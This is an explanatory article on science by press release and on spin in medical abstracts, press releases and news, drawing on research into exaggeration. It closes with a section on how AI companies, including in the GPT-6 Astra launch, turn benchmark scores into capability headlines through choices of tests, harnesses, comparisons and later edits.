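# Science by press release and spin in announcements of AI capabilities

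## What science by press release is and which rule it breaks

Science by press release is the practice of publicising a result through the media before other experts can examine the evidence. People also call it science by press conference, and they nearly always mean it as a criticism, hinting that the researchers wanted attention their peers would not have given them. Critics have accused chemists, drug companies and biologists of it, and now also accuse companies that announce on their own websites what a new artificial intelligence (AI) system can do. Some results announced this way were false and some were true, which makes the term harder to apply than it seems.

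### The normal order of events

In medicine, where most of the rules come from, a research team writes a paper setting out its methods and data and sends it to a journal. Before the journal accepts the paper, the editor has independent experts examine it, a process called peer review. The reviewers look for faulty methods, biased comparisons and conclusions the data don't support. They work from the manuscript and normally trust that the team did what it describes.

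After a paper is accepted, the journal or the university writes a press release and sends it to reporters under embargo, meaning they see the material early if they agree to publish nothing before a set date. The Council of Science Editors, in *2.6 Responsibilities to the Media*, considers an embargo of three to five days reasonable and wants journalists to have the full article when it is available. The delay is meant to prevent hasty mistakes. A reporter with three days and the whole paper can call a scientist who had no part in the work. In *Publication embargo*, the medical publisher BMJ asks authors who have spoken at a conference to give the media nothing further until the article is out, for the similar reason that journalists and readers should have the full reviewed version.

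Spin can still distort results along this route. It is reporting, deliberate or not, that fails to reflect the findings faithfully and could mislead readers, and it can enter at any stage, including the paper itself. Studies of press releases use "exaggeration" more narrowly, to mean a claim stronger than the one in the peer-reviewed paper behind it. *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases* (Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues, 2014) looked for exaggeration by comparing 462 press releases from leading British universities with the papers they described. This method doesn't detect a press release that faithfully repeats a paper's errors, and it can't be used when there is no paper.

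### Gene cloning by press conference

The phrase "science by press release" goes back to March 1980, when the *New England Journal of Medicine* published "Gene Cloning by Press Conference" by Spyros Andreopoulos, who ran the news office of Stanford's medical school. The piece criticized new biotechnology firms, including Biogen and Genentech.

Biogen had given a good example two months earlier, in January 1980, when two of its scientific advisers, Charles Weissmann and Walter Gilbert, announced that they had made interferon, a virus-fighting protein, by splicing genes. According to *Recombinant DNA*, Yih's (1980) hostile account of the industry, Weissmann had barely presented the work to scientists at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) before facing the press. The day after the news appeared, shares rose in Schering-Plough, which held the licence to market Biogen's interferon,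 and in the nickel company that had set Biogen up. Yih quoted an investment service that attributed the timing to Schering-Plough's need for good news, because the company was about to lose its patent on an antibiotic that brought in at least 40% of its worldwide earnings.

None of this made the result false. Yih called the prospect of cheaper interferon a major development. She objected that the publicity kept alive the hope of a cancer cure, when a vice-president of the American Cancer Society conceded that no interferon result so far had beaten conventional treatment. So the case that gave rise to the phrase combined a real laboratory result with an exaggerated account of what it would do for patients. Donald Kennedy, Stanford's president from 1980 to 1992, later said that Andreopoulos's piece first made academic conflicts of interest clear to him, as Spector (2015) recounts in *Spyros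 Andreopoulos, former head of Stanford Medicine's news and public affairs office*.

### The Ingelfinger rule

The journal that printed the complaint already had a policy against the practice. In 1969 its editor, Franz Ingelfinger, wrote that it considered articles on the understanding that authors had contributed them "solely" to the journal, as quoted in the Association of Health Care Journalists' *Health Journalism Glossary*. This ruled out papers that had already appeared elsewhere, including in the news media. Samuel Goudsmit had set a similar policy at *Physical Review Letters* in 1960, but the rule came to be named after Ingelfinger.

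The Ingelfinger rule kept the journal's contents fresh and discouraged researchers from going to the public before review. When critics attacked the policy, Ingelfinger's successor stressed the second purpose. Relman (1981), in *The ingelfinger rule*, described it as a way to discourage the spread of research reports in medical newspapers and the popular media before publication. Others thought freshness mattered more. Times Higher Education's *We ought to get all findings out fast* treats the rule as a marketing strategy that delays useful findings, and gives the example of a paper that the *British Journal of Cancer* held back from the media for almost a month after accepting it. Both readings are probably right, since a rule can protect both the public and a journal's sales, but the month's delay is a drawback either way.

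The rule governs only when a scientist may announce a result, not how strongly they may word the claim or how much data must accompany it. The only penalty for breaking it is that the journal will refuse the paper, which matters much less to a firm seeking a patent or a higher share price than to an academic who needs the publication.

The rule has also loosened. A preprint is a paper made public before peer review, usually on a free server. In 1995 the *New England Journal of Medicine* decided that posting one would disqualify an article from publication, as Resnik recounts in *Electronic Preprints and the Ingelfinger Rule*. The journal now allows submitted manuscripts to be posted on preprint servers, according to its entry in Sherpa Romeo, a database of publishers' policies. Telling newspapers about an accepted paper before it is published still violates many journals' policies, according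 to *Overlapping Publications*, guidance from the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors.

### Three faults under one name

People who accuse someone of science by press release may mean that the publicity came too early, that the wording was too strong for the evidence, or that the researchers withheld evidence others needed to check the claim. These problems have different remedies. Early publicity stops being a problem once the paper comes out, but an overstated claim has to be reworded, and withheld evidence has to be disclosed.

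Cold fusion is the standard example of early publicity, though the announcement was less premature than its reputation suggests. On 23 March 1989 the chemists Stanley Pons and Martin Fleischmann told a press conference at the University of Utah that they had achieved nuclear fusion at room temperature in a glass jar. They claimed about four times as much heat as the electric power they put in. According to the first page of Fleischmann and Pons (1989), *Electrochemically induced nuclear fusion of deuterium*, the journal received the paper on 13 March and a revised version on 22 March, the day before the press conference. The paper was already accepted and in press by then, and it came out in April. The university had reason not to wait for publication, since it wanted to protect patent claims, according to Axios' *The University of Utah claimed it achieved cold fusion 35 years ago* (2024),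 and a physicist at nearby Brigham Young University was about to report related work.

The lack of detail in the announcement did more harm than its early timing. Laboratories around the world rushed to repeat the experiment without knowing how to build it. According to Physics Today's *Fusion in a Flask*, some researchers worked out the size of the cell from newspaper photographs of Pons holding it. A group at the California Institute of Technology had to guess an ingredient of the solution and at first got it wrong. A team of nearly 40 people at MIT began each day by "reviewing the rumors". When the editor of *Nature* asked for more information about a second manuscript, Pons and Fleischmann said they were too busy and withdrew it.

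The university's press release also overstated the discovery's promise. In it, Fleischmann predicted that the discovery would be relatively easy to turn into a usable source of heat and power. A month later the university's president suggested to Congress that it contribute $25 million to $40 million towards a cold fusion institute. By November a panel of the US Department of Energy had found no convincing evidence that any nuclear process produced the heat. Physics Today reported that where experimenters had seen any neutrons, there were about a trillion times too few to account for the heat. The panel estimated that the search had cost American laboratories tens of millions of dollars. Full disclosure in March would probably have reduced that cost.

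In 1998 Andrew Wakefield, an English gastroenterologist, held a press conference about a paper in the *Lancet* that described twelve children and speculated on a link between autism and the combined vaccine for measles, mumps and rubella (MMR). Its authors wrote that they had not proved an association, but Wakefield advised parents to have the three vaccines given separately. The problem was overstatement rather than timing, since the paper had already passed peer review. According to *A dangerous balancing act*, science and health writers saw how weak the evidence was and at first paid the story little attention. Anti-vaccine activists then took it to writers with no scientific training, as a human interest story with two sides. Within a few years MMR accounted for a tenth of all science stories in Britain, and non-specialists wrote more than four fifths of them.

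In 2011 the journalist Brian Deer showed in the *BMJ* that the paper had also misreported the children's medical histories, and the *BMJ*'s editors called the work an "elaborate fraud". Neither the reviewers nor the reporters could have seen this, because the evidence was in patient records that no reader of the paper could consult. The *Lancet* had retracted the paper in 2010, twelve years after publication.

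The French biologist Gilles-Éric Séralini withheld evidence for a much shorter time, and from the scientists who could have checked it. In September 2012 he told a press conference that genetically modified food had caused cancers in rats. A peer-reviewed paper was about to appear, along with a book and a film, and Californians would soon vote on whether to label such food. Journalists who wanted an advance copy of the paper had to sign a confidentiality agreement that barred them from discussing it with independent scientists. An ordinary embargo stops reporters from publishing early but lets them consult outside experts, which this agreement prohibited. The first stories therefore could not include comments from outside experts whom reporters had shown the paper. Other scientists attacked the study as soon as they could read it, and the journal retracted it in 2013.

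### Why peer review does not settle the matter

All three papers passed peer review, and all three claims failed. The cold fusion paper had a visible flaw. Its graph of gamma rays, which Pons and Fleischmann offered as evidence of fusion, showed a peak without the Compton edge, a shoulder that real gamma rays leave in a detector. The paper went from first manuscript to revised version in nine days, and the journal published it with the flaw.

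Sound results have also reached the public without a journal's approval. In 2002 and 2003 the mathematician Grigori Perelman posted a series of preprints proving the Poincaré conjecture, a problem nearly a century old. He never published the proof in a journal, but the preprints contained the whole argument, so other mathematicians could check it, and they concluded that it was right.

Peer review still has value despite the failures of cold fusion, Wakefield and Séralini. Those cases are famous because they went wrong, so they don't show how often reviewed announcements go wrong in general. Resnik concedes that review lets through biased and erroneous work, but still judges it far superior to no review and gives examples of what happens without it. In 1985 three French scientists announced at a press conference that the drug cyclosporine was an effective treatment for AIDS. They never published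 any evidence, and other researchers soon discredited the claim. In 1987 ICN Pharmaceuticals announced that its drug ribavirin slowed the progress of HIV. Its stock rose significantly before the Food and Drug Administration found the claim unwarranted. It would have been useful for readers at the time to ask whether ICN's trial had passed review, and more useful to ask whether anyone outside the company could see the data.

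### When early publicity is right

Medical editors accept that some results should not wait for publication. The ICMJE guidance says that in a public health emergency, researchers should release information with immediate implications for public health without fear that this will prevent its later publication in a journal. Scientists studying the outbreak of SARS, a new and often fatal respiratory disease, told the media many of their findings before journals published them. The guidance also allows early reporting of accepted papers on major therapeutic advances or serious side effects of drugs, preferably by agreement with the editor. Investigators who stop a clinical trial early because the treatment is plainly working have a similar reason to announce their results early. In all these cases, people could die if the results were delayed by a few months. AIDS activists made this argument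 forcefully against researchers who withheld results until publication, and accused them of caring more about their careers than about patients.

Trials stopped early are the exception most open to abuse. A treatment's apparent benefit fluctuates by chance during a trial, so an investigator who stops when the results look good will tend to report too large a benefit. A sponsor with a product to sell has an incentive to do this. The exceptions excuse only early publicity. An emergency does not justify overstating a finding, and it makes withholding data worse. The ICMJE guidance therefore encourages editors to give priority to authors who have made crucial data public without delay.

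### How AI research becomes public

The Ingelfinger rule has never applied to AI researchers. They routinely post preprints, often months before any reviewer has reported, and colleagues read and build on them at once. Peer review happens mostly at conferences, which play the role that journals play in medicine. Volunteer reviewers read complete papers and recommend which to accept, and the major conferences do not penalize authors for posting a preprint first. Releasing a paper before review is therefore normal in AI, so a charge of science by press release is meaningful only if it rests on overstatement or withheld evidence.

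Companies that build large AI models also publish in forms that have no close counterpart in medicine. A launch post is a web page that announces a model and describes what it can do. It usually goes up the day the model becomes available and serves as both press release and advertisement. A technical report is a long document by the company about a model, written like a paper but usually not peer reviewed. A system card is the company's report on the model's tested abilities, risks and safeguards. The company decides what all of these contain and when they appear. Because it isn't submitting them to a journal, no editor can influence those decisions by threatening to refuse publication.

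Much of the evidence in these documents consists of benchmark scores. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare models. The tasks might be a few hundred mathematics problems with known answers, or faults in real software for the model to repair. The score is the share of tasks the model gets right. It can change with the number of attempts the testers allow, the tools they supply and the instructions they write, so an outsider needs to know all of these, as well as the tasks, to check a published score.

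## How exaggeration passes from abstract to press release to news

A medical result usually reaches the public through three texts: the paper's abstract, the press release and the news story. All three usually survive, so a reader can compare them to see at which step a claim was exaggerated. Coders working for Sumner and colleagues needed three to four hours for each set.

### Spin in the abstract

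A randomised trial assigns patients by chance to a new treatment or a comparison, such as a placebo. Before it starts, the investigators name a main outcome, for example survival after two years. If chance could easily explain the difference between the groups on that outcome, the result is not statistically significant, and the trial has failed to show that the treatment works. Trials with this result are convenient for studying spin because it is clear what an honest abstract would report.

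In 2010, Isabelle Boutron and three other researchers made the first systematic count of spin, using 72 such trials, and found it in the conclusions of 58% of the abstracts. *Peer review reduces spin in PCORI research reports* (Mayo-Wilson, Phillips and colleagues, 2021) cites this figure.

Spin takes many forms, and Boutron and Ravaud (2018), in *Misrepresentation and distortion of research in biomedical literature*, group them by the part of the work that the authors misrepresent:

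- **Methods.** Authors describe a study as better designed than it was. Of 2,235 reports in Chinese medical journals that their authors presented as randomised trials, only about 7% met the criteria for real randomisation.
- **Results.** Authors report the outcomes that came out well and omit the rest, or choose a flattering measure. A drug that lowers a risk from two in a thousand to one in a thousand has halved it, which sounds much better than sparing one patient in a thousand.
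- **Interpretation.** The numbers are right and the conclusion doesn't follow from them. Authors may treat the lack of a significant difference as proof that two treatments work equally well, or stress that treated patients improved when the comparison group improved too.
- **Rhetoric.** Authors use persuasive words. The share of abstracts in the PubMed database containing positive words rose from 2% in the late 1970s to 17.5% in 2014.

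Boutron and Ravaud think it is almost impossible to tell whether a given author meant to mislead, misunderstood the statistics or copied what everyone else does.

Later counts were similar to the first. *'Spin' in published biomedical literature* (Chiu, Grundy and Bero, 2017) reviewed 35 studies of spin. Among the studies that covered trials with a non-significant main outcome, the median share of abstracts with spin was 60.5%. *Spin in the Titles and Abstracts of Allergy and Immunology Randomized Controlled Trials* (Hamdan, Niewchas and colleagues, 2025) found it in 35 of 66 trials. *Reporting of primary endpoint and associated spin in randomized myeloma trials* (Singstock, Abdul Khader and colleagues, 2026) looked at trials of treatments for myeloma, a blood cancer. It found spin in 14 of the 22 trials with a non-significant main outcome and in 9 of the 46 with a significant one. Typical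 phrases were "encouraging" and "trend favoring".

These counts cover different specialties, so they can't show whether spin is becoming rarer. They also depend on what the raters count as spin. *Ninety-Seven Percent of Trials Investigating Robotic Interventions in Physiotherapy Contained Abstract Spin* (2026) counted any abstract that failed to mention adverse events, and 90% of the abstracts failed on that item alone.

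Commercial funding is a poor predictor of spin. Hamdan and colleagues found no significant difference in spin between industry-funded trials and others, and Chiu and colleagues judged the evidence inconclusive. In the myeloma trials, spin was more common without industry money (8 of 12 nonprofit trials, against 14 of 54 with at least some industry funding), but the industry-funded trials also succeeded more often, so there were fewer disappointing results to explain away.

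### What the press release adds

In *Misrepresentation of Randomized Controlled Trials in Press Releases and News Coverage*, Yavchitz, Boutron and colleagues (2012) examined 70 press releases about randomised trials and found news stories for 41 of them. Seventeen of those 41 trials had spin in the abstract's conclusions, and for 16 of them the same spin appeared in both the press release and the news. The other 24 abstracts had no spin. Only three of their press releases added any, and journalists repeated it. Only two of the 21 news stories with spin followed a press release without it.

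The press releases also made the treatments look better than the full papers did. Assessors who read the papers judged the treatment beneficial in 38 of the 70 trials, while others who saw only the press releases judged it beneficial in 55. Spotting spin is partly a matter of opinion, and the two raters agreed only moderately before they settled their differences by discussion. Even so, a result as lopsided as 16 out of 17 suggests that most of the spin came from the scientists' own summaries.

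In a 2014 study of university press releases and 668 news stories, Sumner and colleagues put more of the responsibility on the release. They checked whether releases went further than their papers by giving readers more direct advice, applying animal results to humans, or presenting a correlation as a cause. For the third, they used a seven-level scale on which "drinking wine is associated with increased cancer rates" ranks well below "drinking wine increases cancer risk". The stronger claim is a mistake if the evidence is only that wine drinkers get more cancer, since they may differ from other people in other ways. Depending on the type of claim, between 33% and 40% of the relevant press releases went further than the paper.

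The two studies seem to disagree about where exaggeration starts, mainly because they used different baselines. Yavchitz and colleagues compared the abstract with the trial's results, while Sumner and colleagues compared the press release only with the paper. Suppose a trial finds no significant benefit, but the abstract calls the drug promising and the press release repeats the word. Yavchitz and colleagues would record spin that began in the abstract, while Sumner and colleagues would record no exaggeration. Sumner and colleagues acknowledged this and expected their figures to be underestimates.

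The studies also covered different kinds of research. A well-run randomised trial justifies causal language, so a press officer can't exaggerate its findings by presenting a correlation as a cause. Overstatement probably enters at both steps, and the scientists bear some responsibility for each because they normally help draft the university's press release and approve it.

### What an odds ratio of 20 means

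Sumner and colleagues found that 81% of news stories exaggerated a causal claim when the press release had done so, compared with 18% when it had not. Exaggeration was therefore about 4.5 times as common in the first group, though the reported odds ratio of 20 can be misread as meaning 20 times as common.

The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. The odds of exaggerated news were 0.81 divided by 0.19, or about 4.3, when the release was exaggerated, and 0.18 divided by 0.82, or about 0.22, when it wasn't. The ratio between these odds is nearly 20. (The published figure, 19.7, also allows for several stories coming from one release.) But exaggerated news was only 4.5 times as common when the release was exaggerated, since 81% is 4.5 times 18%.

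The gap between the odds ratio and the ratio of the percentages is even wider for animal research. The odds ratio was 56, while the percentages were 86% and just under 10%, a ratio of about nine. The two measures are close only when both percentages are small. Boutron and Ravaud list the use of odds ratios for common events among the ways of presenting results that readers easily misinterpret. Sumner and colleagues printed the percentages beside the odds ratio, but a journalist who quoted only the 56 would have invited that misinterpretation.

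### What replicated

Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues (2016), in *Exaggerations and Caveats in Press Releases and Health-Related Science News*, applied the method to 534 press releases from leading journals. Bratton, Adams and colleagues (2019) repeated the university study with 348 releases from 2014 and 2015. The table gives the share of press releases that contained exaggeration, and the share of news stories that contained it when the release did and when it did not.

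| Type of claim | Press releases | Releases that exaggerated | News exaggerated, after exaggerated release | News exaggerated, after other releases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cause from correlation | Universities, 2011 | 33% | 81% | 18% |
| Cause from correlation | Journals, 2011 | 21% | 80% | 26% |
| Cause from correlation | Universities, 2014–15 | 27% | 82% | 16% |
| Animals to humans | Universities, 2011 | 36% | 86% | 10% |
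| Animals to humans | Universities, 2014–15 | 21% | 72% | 9% |
| Advice | Universities, 2011 | 40% | 58% | 17% |
| Advice | Journals, 2011 | 23% | 46% | 25% |
| Advice | Universities, 2014–15 | 51% | 49% | 60% |

The result for causal claims has been stable. The link for animal research also held up, though exaggeration about animal research became less common. Bratton and colleagues attribute the decline to an agreement in which British universities promised to mention animals in press releases about animal research. Some of the apparent exaggeration had come from press officers who left out the animals to avoid identifying the laboratories.

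The link for exaggerated advice disappeared. Bratton and colleagues suspect that their definition was the reason. If a paper connects chocolate with a lower risk of disease, and a press officer adds a sensible warning not to eat too much of it, the coders have to record the warning as exaggerated advice. The advice figures in the earlier studies are doubtful for the same reason.

All of this evidence is correlational. Some papers may be easy to exaggerate, so that press officers and journalists do so independently. That seems unlikely to be the main explanation, since journalists are known to take quotations and facts from press releases, but these studies can't rule it out.

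### Does exaggeration win coverage?

The three British studies found no clear evidence that cautious press releases get less news coverage, though press officers might reasonably worry that they do. In the 2011 university sample, 57% of releases with exaggerated causal claims got at least one news story, against 50% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In the replication, the figures were 57% and 56%. Among journal press releases, 34% of those with exaggerated advice got coverage, against 53% of the rest.

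A Dutch study of 129 university press releases, which Bratton and colleagues describe, however, found that exaggerated releases were 1.5 times as likely to make the news. The 95% confidence interval, the range of values reasonably compatible with the data, runs from 1.02 to 2.04 and only just excludes no effect. The British intervals are wide too. For causal claims in the replication, the interval runs from a loss of 19 percentage points to a gain of 21. Exaggerated releases did slightly better in seven of the eight British comparisons, though the comparisons share some press releases, so they aren't eight separate tests. A modest gain in coverage is therefore quite possible, and "no clear effect" is a better summary than "no effect".

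In these comparisons, exaggerated press releases may describe more or less exciting research than the others. An experiment recounted by Bratton and colleagues avoids this problem. Researchers gave trainee journalists press releases that differed only in the strength of the causal claim and the presence of a caveat. Neither had a detectable effect on which stories the trainees chose. The trainees said they chose mostly based on the appeal of the topic and the size of the audience.

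### Effects on readers

Boutron and Ravaud describe a 2014 trial that tested whether spin in abstracts influenced 300 researchers who had worked on clinical trials. The investigators took the abstracts of 30 cancer trials with non-significant main outcomes, rewrote them without spin, and gave each participant one version or the other. Those who read the version with spin rated the treatment's likely benefit 0.71 points higher on a scale from 0 to 10. The confidence interval ran from 0.07 to 1.35, so the true effect on these experts may be very small.

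Spin had a larger effect on patients. *Three randomized controlled trials evaluating the impact of "spin" in health news* (Boutron, Haneef and colleagues, 2019) involved 900 people, nearly all patients, recruited from an American online health community. Each person read one news story about a drug, either as published (with the names removed) or in a version without spin. Spin raised the benefit readers expected by 1.7 points out of 10 for stories about laboratory and animal studies, by 1.8 for early trials without randomisation, and by 2.3 for randomised trials. Readers of the original stories about laboratory and animal studies rated the expected benefit at 7.5 on average, although very few drugs at that stage reach patients.

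These differences probably overstate the effect of ordinary spin. The investigators chose stories with a lot of spin, and their rewritten versions added warnings, for instance that fewer than 1% of drugs tested on animals or cells are approved for patients. Part of the difference therefore comes from the warnings rather than from removing the spin. The investigators also had to invite more than 80,000 people to recruit 900, and most of the volunteers were women over 50. Other readers might react less strongly, though this doesn't undermine the comparison between the groups.

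The trials measured opinions, not behaviour. Evidence about behaviour comes from the case of lithium and amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a fatal disease of the nerves that control movement. The paper "Lithium delays progression of amyotrophic lateral sclerosis" reported work on mice and a small group of patients. People with ALS soon began taking lithium, but later research found that it did not help them.

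### Rewording the press release

If journalists copy press releases, more careful releases should produce more careful news. Adams, Challenger and colleagues (2019) tested this in *Claims of causality in health news*, using 312 press releases from nine British press offices. Before publication, they suggested changes to randomly chosen releases, which the press offices could refuse. One change matched the strength of the headline and main claims to the evidence, for example by using "may" when the study was correlational. The other added a sentence on whether the study could establish a cause.

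The randomised comparison gave a weak result. News headlines matched the evidence in 56% of cases where the researchers had set out to correct the causal claims, and in 52% where they had not. For the stories' main claims, the figures were 62% and 60%, with no detectable difference. Explicit statements about causation appeared in 15% and 10% of stories, a difference that could also be due to chance.

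The trial had little chance of finding more, because the two groups of press releases ended up nearly alike. Many press officers were already writing cautiously before they received suggestions, and they rejected some of those suggestions. Among releases on correlational studies, 76% of final headlines were suitably cautious in the group that could receive corrections, compared with 70% in the other group.

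Adams and colleagues therefore also compared the news according to what each release finally contained, regardless of which group it had been in. The differences were much larger. Headlines matched the evidence in 60% of stories when the press release headline did, and in 32% when it did not. A statement about causation appeared in 20% of stories when the release had one, and in under 1% when it had none. This comparison is correlational, though, and press officers who choose careful wording may differ from others in ways that also affect the news. The 20% is still hard to explain unless journalists took the statement from the release, because such statements hardly ever appear in news otherwise.

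Neither comparison found that more cautious press releases got less news coverage. In the randomised comparison, 55% of releases got into the news whether or not the researchers had tried to correct their claims. In the correlational one, 66% of releases with a statement about causation got into the news, against 52% of those without one. A university that wants more accurate news therefore has little to lose by making its press releases more cautious.

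### Peer review as a filter for spin

Much of the spin is already in the abstract, the part of a paper that most people read, so peer reviewers have a chance to remove it before any press officer sees it, but they often don't notice it. *Classification and prevalence of spin in abstracts of non-randomized studies evaluating an intervention* (Lazarus, Haneef and colleagues, 2015) examined 128 published papers and found spin in the conclusions of 102 of the abstracts (80%). The same group then read the reviewers' reports on what appear to be the same 128 papers. According to Boutron and Ravaud's summary, the reviewers failed to identify spin in the abstract's conclusions in 76% of the reports. If the papers are the same, the reviewers missed nearly all the spin in those conclusions.

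Reviewers did catch examples of spin elsewhere, and authors completely deleted about two thirds of them. But some reviewers asked for more spin, and some authors added it. Reviewers' preferences may partly explain this. Boutron and Ravaud describe an experiment in which reviewers received one of two versions of a paper, with identical methods but opposite results. Reviewers were more likely to recommend the version with the positive result, and they found more errors in the methods of the negative one.

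Review can work better when someone is looking for spin. The Patient-Centered Outcomes Research Institute (PCORI), an American funder of medical research, must publish a full report on every project it pays for. Its editors are trained to recognise spin, and because they can't reject a report, they send it back until it meets their standards. Mayo-Wilson and colleagues found that reviewers or editors had commented on spin in 55 of 64 draft reports. Authors dealt with all of these comments in 47 of the 55, changing the text in 38 cases and giving a satisfactory argument against the change in nine. The raters checked only whether authors had responded to the comments, not whether the final reports were free of spin, and the study's first author was also an editor for PCORI. Still, the PCORI reviewers and editors did much better than the journal reviewers.

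The improvement in the reports to the funder hardly carried over to the journal articles, which doctors are more likely to read. Mayo-Wilson and colleagues found 44 journal articles from the same projects to which the comments could have applied, and 27 of them contained the same spin. The spin appeared in 58% of articles accepted after the authors had received PCORI's comments, compared with 63% of earlier ones. Some of the later articles may already have been with the journal when the comments arrived, and some authors may not have seen the comments.

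Comparisons of preprints with their journal versions also suggest that peer review seldom changes a paper's conclusion. In *Comparison of Preprint Postings of Randomized Clinical Trials on COVID-19 and Corresponding Published Journal Articles*, outcomes, analyses, results or conclusions differed between the two versions in 65 of 119 trials, but the main conclusion changed in only two. In *Comparison of Clinical Study Results Reported in medRxiv Preprints vs Peer-reviewed Journal Articles*, the two versions' interpretations agreed in 96.2% of pairs. *Comparison of effect estimates between preprints and peer-reviewed journal articles of COVID-19 trials* cites one study that found only marginal changes in spin across 67 pairs, but another that found significant changes in results and abstract conclusions in 55% of 66 pairs.

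Stable conclusions could mean that the preprints were already sound, or that reviewers left their spin alone. These comparisons also exclude preprints that never reached a journal (33 of the 152 in the COVID-19 sample), so they would not measure most of the good reviewers do if it comes from rejecting bad papers.

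## How AI companies turn test scores into capability claims

Readers can check a medical press release against the paper it describes. A new AI model often has no peer-reviewed paper, and the company's launch post and technical report serve as both publicity and scientific record. Readers can still compare the headline with the tables and footnotes beneath it, or with the scores outsiders get when they repeat the tests.

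In July 2024 Lawrence Chan, a researcher who works on model evaluations, answered "Of course not" in *Can You Trust An AI Press Release?*, but added that specific claims about benchmark scores are almost always correct. Chan blamed the choices companies make when they turn scores into headlines. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, made most of these choices when it launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, and outsiders examined that launch closely.

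### Choosing the tests

OpenAI called Astra "the world's most intelligent and aligned model" in its launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*. The opening paragraph gives three scores: 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems; 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games without instructions; and 100% on ExploitBench, where a model has to turn known software flaws into working attacks.

The tables further down show weaker results. On Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, Astra scored 57.2% and Claude Fable 5.1, from OpenAI's rival Anthropic, scored 65.0%. On the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several benchmarks, Astra scored 61.2, barely above OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol (60.9), and below Fable 5.1 (65.7). So OpenAI published the evidence against its own headline, much as a medical paper with spin in its abstract usually includes the disappointing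 result in its tables.

Readers are less likely to notice a missing test. OpenAI defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", and in 2025 it released GDPval, a benchmark of work tasks from 44 occupations. OpenAI reported no GDPval result for Astra, according to EconoTimes (2026). The testing firm Artificial Analysis found that Astra got worse on an economically weighted set of tasks, according to TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. No company can publish every result, but the missing one concerned the ability that OpenAI's president was about to claim.

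### Choosing the settings and the rivals

A model's score depends partly on its harness, the software that supplies tools and controls what information carries over from one step to the next. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs ARC-AGI-3, tested Astra with two harnesses and published both results on launch day in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness, which keeps only the notes a model writes for itself. It scored 99.9%, at a lower cost, with a harness that preserved its hidden reasoning between steps and condensed long histories.

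OpenAI had a reasonable case for using the higher number. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026), OpenAI argued that the standard harness understated what its models could do, because they work best when they remember what they have done. According to The Decoder, François Chollet, who created the benchmark, accepted general-purpose settings that any customer can use, "as long as the settings and the cost are clearly reported".

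The comparison with other models is harder to defend. OpenAI's table put Astra's 99.9% beside Sol's 7.8%, which came from the standard harness. A footnote disclosed Astra's settings but not that Sol's were different. OpenAI could have used the 38.3% it had reported for Sol five weeks earlier, with the same two settings as Astra.

| Model | Standard harness | Harness that retains reasoning |
|---|---|---|
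| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | 38.3% |

The 38.3% is OpenAI's own figure and probably comes from a different set of puzzles, since the company described it as triple, not five times, the score without the settings. Either column still shows a very large improvement. TNW's *OpenAI says it has overtaken Anthropic* pointed out that the jump was not marketing alone, because ARC Prize ran the Astra tests itself. But the comparison that spread was 99.9% against 7.8%, and TNW later admitted printing it without the caveat.

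Chan found the same habits in 2024. OpenAI's announcement of GPT-4o reported a score of 88.7% on a test of general knowledge, which the model achieved when instructed to reason step by step. Its rivals' scores came from tests without that instruction. Tested the same way, GPT-4o scored 87.2%. Two months earlier, Anthropic had compared its new Claude 3 Opus with year-old scores for GPT-4, although the newer GPT-4 Turbo beat Opus on more than half of the benchmarks used to test both. Chan did not think this was necessarily deliberate, because companies update their models often and outsiders struggle to find the right version to compare.

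### How big a lead has to be

GPQA Diamond is a benchmark of 198 graduate-level science questions. Suppose a model gets 85% of them right. It would score a little higher or lower on a different set of 198 questions of the same kind. The standard error measures how large that variation typically is. It is the square root of p(1 − p)/n, where p is the score as a fraction and n is the number of questions. In this example, it is the square root of 0.85 × 0.15 / 198, which is about 0.025, or 2.5 percentage points.

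A rival model that scores 83% has a standard error of about 2.7 points. If the two scores are independent, the standard error of the difference is the square root of 2.5² + 2.7², or about 3.7 points. Two equally good models would then score at least two points apart more than half the time.

Both models answer the same questions, which can make the comparison more precise, but not enough to rule out chance as the explanation for a two-point lead on GPQA Diamond. A lead of that size is four questions. In the best case for the leader, the models differ only on those four. If each disagreement were equally likely to favour either model, all four would favour the same one an eighth of the time. In OpenAI's tables, Astra leads Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash on this benchmark by 96.0% to 95.3%, a gap of between one and two questions.

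A chart can make such a gap look important if its axis starts just below the lowest score. Charts can also be wrong. When OpenAI presented GPT-5 in August 2025, the bar for 52.8% in one chart was taller than the bar for 69.1%, which was the same height as the bar for 30.8%. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called it a "mega chart screwup". The launch post had the correct version.

### Scores that changed after publication

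OpenAI also revised the Astra post after publishing it. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, compared archived copies and found that five metrics had changed within hours. Astra's hallucination rate, meaning how often it presents false statements as fact, went from 4.2% to 2% on an internal test and later back to 4.2%. Fable 5.1's score on FrontierMath Tier 4 fell from 87.8% to 78%, rose to 83%, and eventually returned to 87.8%. These scores match 36, 32 and 34 correct answers out of 41, so the ten-point change may reflect a difference of four problems.

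Some of the changes made Astra look worse by comparison. Two Claude models scored higher on a health benchmark, and Sol's score on a security test doubled until OpenAI noticed that it reflected a reasoning level customers could not buy. OpenAI told Forlini that most evaluations vary by a few points and that it had made fixes to give its best estimate. Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, raised the possibility of "benchmaxxing", or rerunning tests under different conditions to get the highest score.

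OpenAI discloses part of this in a note under the tables, which describes the scores as "the maximum at any effort". The draft it sent to journalists gave 98.6% for ARC-AGI-3, the score ARC Prize recorded at Astra's highest reasoning effort. The published 99.9% came from a lower effort level that happened to score higher. But the numbers that changed most eventually returned to their original values, which looks more like the result of haste than a deliberate choice.

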